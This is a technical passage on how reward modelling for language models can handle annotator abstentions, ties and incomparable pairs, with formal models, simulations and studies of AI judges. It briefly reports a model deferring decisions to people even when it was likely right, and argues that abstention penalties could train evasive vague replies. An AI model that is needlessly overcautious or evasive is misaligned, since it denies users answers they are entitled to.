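Developers usually train one reward model for everyone, so the group results are more relevant to them. When the researchers trained the models on half the answers of 100 people who could flip a coin, the neural network predicted the remaining answers best, scoring −0.77. The small-difference formula scored −0.87, and a mixture of two formulas did no better. With only 20 people's answers, the network scored −1.55, worse than random answering. A flexible model may therefore predict better when data is plentiful, though its predictions don't explain why people abstain.

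### Abstaining because objectives conflict

Drago and colleagues propose a better model of conflict, the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model. The annotator judges the responses on several objectives, and the model uses the difference between A and B on each one. The scores for the four possible answers are

A better: s / 2

B better: −s / 2

Equally good: α

Incomparable: γ × c + β.

Here s is the sum of the differences, and c measures their spread as the square root of the sum of their squared deviations from the average. The parameters α and β set how readily the annotator declares a tie or incomparability, and γ sets how much conflict matters. A softmax again gives the probabilities. With a single objective and no "incomparable" option, this is Davidson's model of ties.

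With two objectives, c is the distance between the two differences divided by √2. On the mining pair, A is 5 points better on economic benefit and 7 points worse on respect, so s is −2 and c is 12/√2, or about 8.5. The table compares this pair with three others, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

| A's advantage on benefit and respect | A better | B better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
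| 0 and 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| −1 and −1 | 5.4% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 14.7% |
| 5 and −7 (the mining pair) | 0.5% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 92.3% |
| 5 and 0 | 58.5% | 0.4% | 13.0% | 28.1% |

The last row shows a weakness in the model. A is better on one objective and equal on the other, so the objectives don't conflict, but the model predicts that the annotator will call the pair incomparable 28% of the time. This happens because c rises whenever the differences are unequal, even if none of them favours B. If γ were 1, the figure would be 70%. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, a preference for the better response is more likely than incomparability in such cases if γ is below about 0.71. With more than three objectives, no value of γ does this while meeting their other requirements.

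The model also assumes that people answer "incomparable" because their objectives conflict. Drago and colleagues explicitly set aside cases where the annotator lacks information or finds the question ambiguous. If the interface has only one button for abstaining, the model will treat abstentions caused by a lack of information as conflicts between objectives.

### Why the training loss can't be convex

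The loss for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model is convex in the reward gap, so it has no false minimum where training could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that no model of incomparability can have a convex loss for all four outcomes if it meets some modest requirements. The model must make a clear preference the most likely outcome when one response is far better on everything, a tie the most likely when the responses are equal, and incomparability the most likely when each response is far better on something.

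The proof considers pairs of responses along a line where response A's gain on one objective equals its loss on the other. The two responses are equal in the middle of the line, and the conflict between the objectives is extreme at both ends.

Incomparability is the most likely of four outcomes at each end, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss, −log P, stays bounded. A convex curve that rises anywhere keeps rising without limit in that direction. A convex loss that stays bounded at both ends must therefore be flat, so incomparability has the same probability all along the line. In the middle, a tie must be more likely than incomparability, so that probability is below 1/2.

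If the probability of a tie stayed above zero at one end, convexity would make ties at least as likely there as in the middle. But ties must be more likely than incomparability in the middle and less likely at the ends, so their probability must fall to zero at both ends. There, A and B share the probability not taken by incomparability. Neither can be as likely as incomparability, which has a probability below 1/2, so both have a probability above zero at each end. By the earlier argument, their probabilities must be constant too. The probability of a tie would then also be constant, and since it is zero at the ends, it would be zero in the middle, where a tie must be the most likely outcome. The requirements therefore contradict convexity.

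An "incomparable" label should have a high loss when the responses are equal and a low loss when they conflict in either direction, so its loss has a hump in the middle and is not convex. The label doesn't show which response is better on which objective, and training can settle on the wrong assignment. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a procedure that finds the best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems. Otherwise, their guarantee for a fit that gets stuck includes an error term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The lack of convexity matters less for reward models built on large neural networks, because their losses are already not convex in the parameters.

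### What discarding incomparable pairs loses

The second and third rows of the table have the same sum, −2, so in both the odds favour B over A by exp(2), or 7.4 to 1. If the developer discards the "incomparable" answers, both rows become 6.3% for A, 46.8% for B and 46.8% for a tie. In general, the three remaining probabilities depend only on s and α. Discarding incomparable pairs therefore does not change the summed utility, provided the model is correct, but it removes all the evidence about the separate objectives. The developer can no longer distinguish a pair on which B is slightly better on both objectives from one on which the objectives conflict sharply.

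If the penalty strength τ is 1, a language model trained on the sum would therefore favour B by 7.4 to 1 even on the mining pair, which the annotator would call incomparable 92% of the time.

Keeping the "incomparable" answers doesn't fully recover the objectives either. Drago and colleagues show that with two objectives, the developer can identify them only up to swapping their names and rescaling the amount of conflict. For example, doubling every difference's distance from the average while halving γ gives the same probabilities. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit equally well. Collecting more four-way labels wouldn't remove this ambiguity, so the developer would have to ask annotators what they were weighing.

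### Separate thresholds for conflict and indifference

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, also assume that a person has several priorities, but they add up the evidence for each option separately. For each priority that favours A, multiply its weight by the size of A's advantage, and add the results to get the evidence for A. Do the same for B. Two thresholds then determine the person's state of mind:

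- If the total evidence for both options is below the first threshold, the person is indifferent.
- If the total is high enough but the difference between the two sides, as a share of the total, is below the second threshold, the person is in conflict.
- Otherwise, the person prefers the option with more evidence.

Suppose an annotator weights economic benefit and respect equally, at 0.5 each, and both thresholds are 0.25. If A is 0.5 better on benefit and 0.7 worse on respect, the evidence is 0.25 for A and 0.35 for B. The total is 0.6, which is above the first threshold, but the difference is only 17% of the total, which is below the second, so the annotator is in conflict. If B is instead 0.1 better on both, the evidence is 0 for A and 0.1 for B. The difference is again 0.1, but the total is also 0.1, which is below the first threshold, so the annotator is indifferent. The paper's own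 example of indifference is a runaway trolley that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, and its example of conflict is one that will kill either your mother or 1,000 strangers.

Unlike Drago and colleagues' model, this one never classes a pair as conflicted when every relevant priority favours the same option. It also has some indirect support from the second kidney study. Flanigan and Si describe their version of conflict as a hybrid of the small-difference and "both good" formulas, and those two most often fitted best in that study among people who had the option of flipping a coin.

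Flanigan and Si also looked for signs of indecision in 20 interviews about kidney allocation that Keswani and colleagues had conducted. Each participant talked through three comparisons. Flanigan and Si coded the transcripts by hand and with a language model, noting back-and-forth reasoning, hedging, self-correction, discomfort with choosing and statements that the choice was difficult. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and signs on two or more comparisons in 8. One participant, choosing between a parent who would live 10 more years and someone without dependants who would live 20, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." However, people often hedge and correct themselves when thinking aloud, so these figures don't show how many participants would have abstained.

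The model also shows how an annotator who seems indifferent could have strong views. Suppose someone cares only that kidneys go equally to two groups of patients. Who should get one kidney then depends on who gets the others. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind don't affect answers to single comparisons, so comparisons alone can't reveal how much the person cares about them. In their model, such a person would have no evidence for either side and would count as indifferent. They suggest asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret the comparisons.

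### What the simulations found

Flanigan and Si used simulated people to test whether recording indecision helps. Each person had five priorities with random weights, and the learner estimated these weights from 100 comparisons, each chosen as the most informative of 50 random candidates. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated weights, with a maximum of 2.

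With both thresholds at 0.4, the average error after 100 comparisons was 0.014 when the learner used reports of conflict and indifference, and 0.34 when it dropped them. The error was 0.16 under an ideal forced choice, in which people answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts even when in conflict. With both thresholds at 0.6, the error was 0.012 when the learner used the reports and 0.62 when it dropped them.

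An answer of "conflict" is informative because it puts both a lower and an upper bound on the weights. In the example with differences of 0.5 and −0.7, ignoring noise, a preference for A would mean that the weight on economic benefit is above 0.70, and a preference for B would mean that it is below 0.46. An answer of "conflict" would mean that it is between 0.46 and 0.70.

Dropping these answers wastes data and can also exaggerate the preference. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A in an ideal forced choice are 1, which means odds of 2.7 to 1. If the total evidence is 0.5 and the conflict threshold is 0.4, the simulated person chooses A 27% of the time, chooses B 5% of the time and reports conflict 68% of the time. Among the answers that remain, the odds favour A by 5.7 to 1, the same exaggeration as in Rao and Kupper's model. But in Drago and colleagues' model, discarding conflicted pairs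 leaves the odds unchanged. The two models describe the same experience of being torn, but deletion causes bias in only one of them, so we can't tell from the simulations whether it does for real annotators.

The benefits were smaller for decisions than for weights. After 25 comparisons with the thresholds at 0.4, a system that acted on the learned weights lost an average of 0.03% of the available utility if it had learned from indecision, 1.2% if it had learned from ideal forced choices, and 1.8% if it had dropped indecision. With the thresholds at 0.6, the loss from dropping indecision was 5.4%. A single button for indecision worked almost as well as separate buttons for conflict and indifference, and a learner that had to estimate the thresholds did about as well as one that was given them. Ideal forced choice did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided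 about nearly everything.

Real people might not answer a forced choice in the ideal way. In another simulation, with both thresholds at 0.25, undecided people tossed a coin, followed their most important decisive priority or chose the candidate most like themselves. The weight errors reached 14% to 24% of the maximum. The average utility loss was still only 0.5% to 2.6%, but the loss on the worst possible decision was 17% to 39%.

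Flanigan and Si point out two assumptions that favour their method. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, whereas real people might abstain to avoid effort. The learner also chose its own comparisons, and abstentions might be less informative if comparisons were random, as in many preference datasets. In addition, the learner that used indecision was given the form of the model that generated the answers. The gains were much smaller in Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan's test with real abstentions, although that task was assigning categories, not comparing options.

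### Training language models on ties

Researchers have used three-outcome models to train language models, but mainly to handle ties. Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in direct preference optimisation with those of Rao and Kupper and of Davidson, and tested the change on translation and summarisation. For each sentence to be translated, a language model produced 32 translations, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, the tied pairs were those with the smallest reward gaps under an already trained model.

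Adding the tied pairs to ordinary training, with the slightly better text labelled as the winner, lowered performance. Models trained on both kinds of pairs with either tie formula performed about as well as those trained only on clear pairs, and stayed closer to the original language model. The tie formulas also helped the models recognise ties. On new translation pairs, a model trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 33% of ties and 87% of clear pairs under Rao and Kupper's rule. A model trained with that rule on both kinds correctly classified 72% of ties and 75% of clear pairs.

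The model trained only on clear pairs often assigned very different rewards to translations of nearly equal quality. Its reward gaps on tied pairs averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13. Training with Rao and Kupper's formula gave an average of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Optimisation can magnify large, arbitrary gaps, which is a good reason to keep genuine ties in the training data.

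Liu and colleagues (2024) likewise found that a reward model using Rao and Kupper's formula did better than the standard one on data with ties. Language models had labelled the ties, and the researchers name the lack of human labels as their main limitation. They also propose adjusting the training loss on datasets that never offered a tie, because undecided annotators who pick at random shrink the reward gap. The gap shrinks by at most log[(1 + θ²) / (2θ)], which is 0.22 when θ is 2 and 0.51 when θ is 3. A developer has to get θ from another source, because how often people would have declared a tie can't be estimated from a dataset without ties.

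### Why a refusal is not a tie

None of these experiments included a person who refused to compare two texts, and it would be a mistake to model such a refusal as a tie. Ties move the two rewards closer together. If every annotator refuses to compare the mining responses because A puts a price on the hill, a tie formula gives A and B equal rewards, even if everyone would have picked B.

If A and B have equal rewards and correcting a minor error in A raises its reward by 0.2, then with τ at 0.1 the trained model would favour the corrected A over B by about 7 to 1. But an annotator who objects to pricing the hill would object just as much after the correction.

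A tie formula also can't account for abstainers favouring one side. The true reward gap on the mining pair is −0.16, but when the developer counts the 30 abstentions as ties, Davidson's formula gives 0.47 and Rao and Kupper's gives 0.36, so both wrongly rank A higher.

In the models of McElfresh and colleagues, Drago and colleagues, and Flanigan and Si, swapping A and B leaves the chance of abstaining unchanged, so an abstention can't count as evidence for one response over the other. This is appropriate for people who have no preference, but if people are hiding a preference, the developer needs a model in which abstaining depends on the unseen choice, such as the one Dittrich and colleagues fitted to students' answers about immigration.

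### Choosing a model

A developer can compare these models by how well they predict answers they weren't trained on. The test set must include abstentions, because a model can predict choices well and abstentions badly. If the reward model is meant to represent people who haven't labelled anything, the developer should hold back every answer from some annotators, not just some answers from each.

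The test set also has to be large. In the second kidney study, the log-likelihoods of the two leading formulas differed by 0.02 per answer. If a difference of that size has a standard deviation of 0.3 across answers, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 1,800 held-out answers, or more if many come from the same people. Collecting that many is feasible from a group but not from an individual annotator.

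Carefully chosen comparisons can distinguish the models with less data. If annotators abstain often when both responses are poor but rarely when both are good, the small-difference formula is wrong. When response A is much better on one objective and equal on the rest, Drago and colleagues' model predicts some answers of "incomparable", whereas Flanigan and Si's predicts no conflict. The answers from the second kidney study are public, so researchers could also fit both models to them. This would test conflict more fairly than using the formula that scores an option only by its weakest feature.

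A model can predict well without having the right explanation. Two tie models fitted Agresti's typewriter data almost equally well, yet they can imply different reward gaps. The developer should therefore compare each model's predictions with the reasons that annotators gave. If a conflict model predicts abstentions well but annotators mostly say that both responses were bad, its estimates of their objectives are probably meaningless. Stated reasons can be rationalisations, but the developer can check them by changing the responses. Annotators who abstained because both responses were bad should start to choose when one response improves substantially.

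Different reasons for abstaining may need different models, even within one dataset. "Equally good" can be modelled with a tie formula, and "cannot compare" with a model of conflict. If annotators say they lack the knowledge to judge, or that the decision belongs to the community, the developer can use the prompt to predict how often they will abstain, without letting this affect the rewards. If annotators object to something that only one response does, the developer should ask some of them which response they would pick before choosing a formula.

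## Using abstentions in training, and when AI does the labelling

Predicted abstentions affect a chatbot only if the developer uses them in training. Suppose the councillor asks how much the sacred hill is worth. The chatbot could answer $40 million (response A) or decline to name a price (response B), and the abstention model predicts that 30% of annotators would refuse to compare the two. The developer could lower the scores of responses that annotators often refuse to compare, keep the 30% as a separate number, or score economic benefit and respect for the community separately without deciding how to weigh them.

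### Putting abstention into the score

A single score is convenient because the rest of the training procedure can stay the same. The developer could use

new score = r − c × a,

where a is the response's predicted abstention rate and c is the size of the penalty. But people abstain from comparisons, not from responses. If A and B both get the 30%, the penalty cancels from the reward gap and has no effect. Averaging over more comparisons breaks the tie but spreads the blame. Suppose response C also declines to name a price, and annotators refuse 30% of comparisons between A and either of the others, but only 5% of those between B and C. The averages are 30% for A and 17.5% for B and C. With c at 2, A loses 0.60 and the other two lose 0.35 each, although nobody objects to them.

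A chatbot trained on these scores would name a price less often, even for a court or insurer that needs an estimate. But the net penalty on A is only 0.25, so slightly better writing could make up for it. The score also no longer shows why A lost points.

The penalty does more harm when people object to the comparison rather than to either response. For the hospital director with one liver and two equally sick boys, annotators might accept either recommendation but refuse to rank them. Suppose they refuse 75% of comparisons between the two recommendations, but only 5% of those between a recommendation and a vague reply. The average refusal rate is then 40% for each recommendation and 5% for the vague reply. If a recommendation is better than the vague reply by 0.5, a c of 2 puts the vague reply ahead by 0.2. With the penalty strength τ at 0.1, training would favour the recommendation by about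 150 to 1 without the abstention penalty, but favours the vague reply by about 7 to 1 with it.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it shows that the formula can't distinguish a response that avoids an objectionable trade-off from one that avoids the question.

Offering more options can help show what people object to. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) recruited 31 people for two experiments on moral dilemmas. One offered only the original two options, and the other added a compromise and an option that reframed the problem. A developer could offer similar additions to annotators who abstain. Those who readily pick the compromise probably objected to the original set of options.

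### Keeping a separate prediction

Instead of changing the reward, the developer can use the predicted abstention rate to decide how strongly to optimise it. The uncorrected reward gap on the mining pair was 0.47, which favours A by about 100 to 1 when τ is 0.1. Raising τ to 1 on prompts with many predicted abstentions lowers those odds to 1.6 to 1. If the original model was equally likely to write either response, about 62% of users who asked would get a price. The system's responses would no longer match almost entirely what the people who answered preferred, but similar users would get different responses.

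A written rule would be more consistent. For example, when the predicted rate is above 25%, the system could give the $40 million estimate, explain how economists reached it, and add that many people reject pricing such a site. The developer has to write and defend this rule, because the prediction doesn't indicate what a good response would be. The system also has to draft at least two responses to get a prediction, which takes more computing.

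Another possible rule is to refer the question to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that a system with well-calibrated confidence should do this when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of a referral ÷ cost of a mistake).

If a mistake is four times as bad as a referral, the threshold for accepting a prediction is a 75% chance that it is correct. A small language model trained on worked examples of this calculation made the right decision almost every time, even on a type of task left out of training. But each prompt stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and without that figure the model was right about 84% of the time. Nobody can supply such a figure for a question about the price of a sacred hill, and a 30% abstention rate does not mean a 30% chance of error, so the threshold would have to be a policy decision.

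### Leaving the trade-off open

The developer could also keep several scores. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on a method in which several reward outputs share one network and together represent how people's preferences vary. In the earlier example, A was 5 points better on economic benefit and 7 points worse on respect for the community. If the councillor asked for a price, the system could describe what the mine would bring in and what the community would lose, without converting one into the other.

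Keeping separate scores preserves the most information, but ordinary RLHF needs a single number, so someone has to choose how to weight them. A wins if economic benefit gets more than about 58% of the weight, the point at which 5 points of benefit make up for 7 points of respect. People who hold the hill sacred reject this kind of trade-off. The developer could forbid any response that puts a price on the hill, but this would deny the estimate to everyone else. Separate scores also cost more to collect, since the four-way labels in Drago and colleagues' multi-objective model don't fully identify the objectives.

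For most developers, predicting the abstention rate separately from the score is probably the best starting point, because they can still turn the prediction into a penalty later. If they build the penalty into the score from the start, they can't recover the abstention rate from that score.

### What reward models do when people disagree

Disagreement between annotators is different from abstention by one annotator. If 50 annotators pick A and 50 pick B, all 100 may be certain. Abstentions can also hide disagreement. If 45 annotators pick A, 2 pick B and 53 abstain because they object to putting a price on the hill, 96% of the answers left after dropping the abstentions favour A.

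Most of the research concerns disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight or a tie. The researchers read samples of these pairs and found that most disagreements reflected personal taste or an ambiguous prompt, not mistakes. Response length was a factor in about 40%.

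They then trained reward models and measured the gap in reward between the two responses in new pairs. For one model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, the average gap was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 where each response had annotators who strongly preferred it, and 0.86 where most called a tie. A system trained on these rewards would therefore learn to favour one response in contested pairs almost as strongly as in agreed ones.

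Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small gaps could identify contested pairs. They measured how often a model rated a contested pair as more divisive than an uncontested one, which guessing would get right half the time. Models with a single score were right 40% to 49% of the time, even when trained on every annotator's label. Models that predicted a range of rewards were right 58% to 65% of the time, and the best of them predicted preferences about as accurately as the single-score models. An older method that ignored ties predicted preferences much less accurately, at 53% and 57% compared with 66% and 68%. It also ignored preference strength and treated the two rewards as independent, so ignoring ties may not explain the difference.

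In theory, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to every label can distinguish unanimity from an even split, because it gives an even split a reward gap of zero. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that a pooled reward model can't make this distinction. But the model can't distinguish an even split from shared indifference, and if the developer keeps only majority labels, a 3–2 vote counts the same as a 5–0 vote. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that majority labels made hate-speech classifiers overconfident on contested posts, and hypothesized that reward models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues' results support this hypothesis, at least for the models they tested.

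More recent reward models can represent disagreement in more detail. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lists methods that predict a mean and variance, a probability for each category, or the outputs of several models. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small network that turns random noise into a reward for a given response. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of rewards, which can have several peaks if people judge the response differently. The distributions had more distinct peaks on responses that people disagreed about more. The researchers used these distributions to reject uncertain judgments and to score responses cautiously, with a low estimate of the reward instead of the average.

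Cautious scoring is the closest tested method to penalising abstention, and it could encourage evasion for the same reason. The benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics, code, factual accuracy and safety, so good results on them don't rule out evasion. The version trained on comparisons used 273,000 pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response, so its training data had no examples of people declining to choose. Its uncertainty is therefore not a prediction that people would decline.

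### Offering language models a coin flip

Developers increasingly use language models to label comparisons, so it matters whether these models abstain when people would. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave eight models 14 of the patient pairs that McElfresh and colleagues had used. Each model judged every pair 60 times and could choose either patient or a coin flip.

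People in the original study flipped the coin on 30% of questions, but most of the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped it most often, though much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. When the researchers asked each question without showing the earlier ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin on two of the pairs, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each did so on one. At a very high temperature, which makes output more random, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always flipped the coin, but much of their output was gibberish.

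The models also varied less when they had to choose a patient. They picked the less popular patient in 0.2% to 6.3% of their responses, compared with 17.3% for people. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because 60 answers from one model are more like repeated answers from one person than answers from 60 people. About a fifth of the people who could flip the coin in McElfresh and colleagues' second study also never did. A model that never flips may resemble them, but a dataset labelled only by that model omits the indecision of people who do flip.

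Dickerson and colleagues then tried to train four open models to be indecisive. They trained the models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's remaining 10. Before training, the models never flipped the coin and predicted 41% to 46% of people's answers correctly. Afterwards they flipped it often, and accuracy rose to between 56% and 66%. But more than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models did not flip it in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

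If people flipped the coin on 30% of these questions too, a model flipping at random would be wrong on 70% of its flips, so the trained models may have been only slightly better than chance at choosing when to flip. This may be partly because the prompts described the patients but not the person deciding, and people differ greatly in how readily they flip. In a separate test, simple statistical models fitted to 20 of one person's answers predicted 71% to 76% of that person's other answers. Putting the same 20 answers in a language model's prompt gave no consistent improvement.

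All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that newer and larger models, such as GPT-5.1, were more decisive on moral dilemmas than older ones, and suggests that preference training penalises non-committal responses. Zhang and colleagues found a similar bias in an AI judge, a language model that evaluates responses. On ambiguous prompts, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.9 to those that asked for clarification. On contested pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the compliant response won 68% of the time and lost 18%.

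### How the question affects an AI judge's abstentions

Language models can abstain. Llama 3.3 70B almost never flipped the coin in the kidney study, but when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju let it refer everyday decisions such as loan approvals to a person, it tended to refer them even when its predictions were very likely to be right.

An AI judge's abstention rate depends heavily on the judging format. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines pairwise judging as choosing one of two responses, so the judge cannot abstain. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two formats on the same 7,000 pairs, and *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tried three prompting schemes on five open models. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) counted a tie whenever swapping the order of two texts changed the winner.

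| Judge and format | Pairs with no winner |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, choosing A, B or "tie" | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, scoring each response separately out of 100 | 59.8% |
| Five open models, required to pick | 0% |
| The same five models, with two schemes that allow "no selection" | 71–84% and 82–94% |
| Several models, counting reversals when the order changes | about 24–45% |

These rates come from different tasks, but they vary enough within each study to show that "no winner" isn't a stable measure of indecision. A judge can give equal scores because it uses only a few values, and it may reverse its verdict when the texts are swapped only because it favours whichever comes first.

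Even if an AI judge abstains at the right overall rate, it may abstain on the wrong pairs. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined a grammar test where the judge picks the acceptable sentence from each pair. A panel of three AI judges found 11% of the pairs whose official answer people doubted, while panels of three people found 46%. Having an AI judge rate each sentence separately raised the AI figure to between 38% and 52%, but produced more false alarms. Grammar is less contentious than some labelling tasks, but a panel of AI judges can evidently agree on items that people find doubtful.

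### Why correction fails on AI labels

Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback instead of collecting human data, and that nobody outside the leading developers knows how much human data and AI feedback those developers use for their latest models. Suppose a developer replaces the 100 annotators on the mining pair with 100 labels from a model that always picks A. The new dataset has 100 choices of A and no missing labels, so it no longer records that 27 annotators chose B and 30 abstained.

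Missing-data methods can't recover the abstentions from this dataset. The response indicator is 1 for every label, so every weight is 1. A selection model has no abstentions to fit, and the bounds on A's support shrink to a single value, 100%. This apparent certainty describes only the labelling model, and collecting more labels from the same model wouldn't help.

Checking the AI labels against people's forced choices might not reveal the problem. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice with asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable. A person and an AI judge might both find "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable labels for a comment, but seem to disagree because they pick different ones when forced to choose. In a comparison of five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the model selected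 by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

The most direct remedy is to keep some human labels. A developer with 100,000 AI-labelled pairs could show a random 2,000 to people who are allowed to abstain, and train the abstention model on their answers. If one person judges each pair, 200 pairs on one subject are enough to estimate a 30% abstention rate to within about 6 percentage points. This costs far less than labelling everything by hand, but rare subjects need more pairs than the random sample provides. The developer could also train the AI labeller to abstain, and should then check that it abstains on the same pairs as people do, since matching only their overall rate is much easier.

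### Skipping to save effort

Human abstentions can be misleading too, because some annotators will skip to save time. Paying the same for every comparison, whether or not the annotator answers, makes this worse. At 50 cents each, someone who spends three minutes per comparison earns $10 an hour, while someone who skips every ten seconds earns $180. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but the developer then pays for slow work. Removing the skip button doesn't help either, because a careless annotator can click A or B just as quickly, and that click looks like a real preference.

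Easy comparisons on uncontroversial subjects are a better check for careless skipping. Suppose careful annotators skip 2% of comparisons in which one response is plainly better, and careless ones skip 30%. If each annotator sees 20 of these and the developer flags anyone who skips three or more, the check catches about 96% of careless annotators and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of careful ones. For an annotator who labels 400 comparisons, the 20 checks are 5% of the total. They won't catch someone who answers the easy comparisons and skips whatever takes long to read, so the developer should also compare the time annotators spend before skipping with the length of the responses.

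Excluding every annotator with a high overall skip rate takes less work but can recreate the original bias. In the example of the willing and reluctant annotators, removing the reluctant ones would raise A's apparent support to 70%, when the true figure is 46%.

### Skipping to sway the result

Whether strategic skipping works depends on what the developer does with abstentions. Suppose 60 annotators prefer A and 40 prefer B. If the developer deletes abstentions, a B supporter who skips helps A, because A's score lead over B rises from log(60/40) = 0.405 to log(60/39) = 0.431. If the developer also lowers A's score by c times the abstention rate, that skip lowers A's score by 0.01 × c. Skipping then helps B more than voting for B if c is above about 2.5, which is 1 divided by B's share of the vote.

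A threshold gives the minority even more power. If the system stops recommending A when more than 25% of annotators abstain, the 40 supporters of B can block A by skipping together. Under HelpSteer3's rule for "Neither response is valid", a single annotator has a veto. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* notes that voting rules differ in how well they resist strategic voting, and the same is true of rules for handling abstentions. Strategic skipping is probably more likely in a public consultation than in paid labelling, where annotators may not know how the developer uses their answers.

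The randomised test of forced and optional formats can't distinguish strategic skippers from people who sincerely object to pricing the hill, because both would pick B if forced. Some people may skip both because they object and because they hope the system will stop naming prices. Filtering out their abstentions would remove the objection that the "will not compare" button is meant to record.

A developer can test whether incentives affect skipping by randomly assigning annotators to one of two rules. The developer tells one group that it will discard skipped comparisons, and the other that it will review comparisons that many annotators skip. A higher skip rate in the second group suggests that some annotators skip to influence the outcome. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 700 independent judgments in each group. The developer must also follow both rules, which means paying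 for the reviews.
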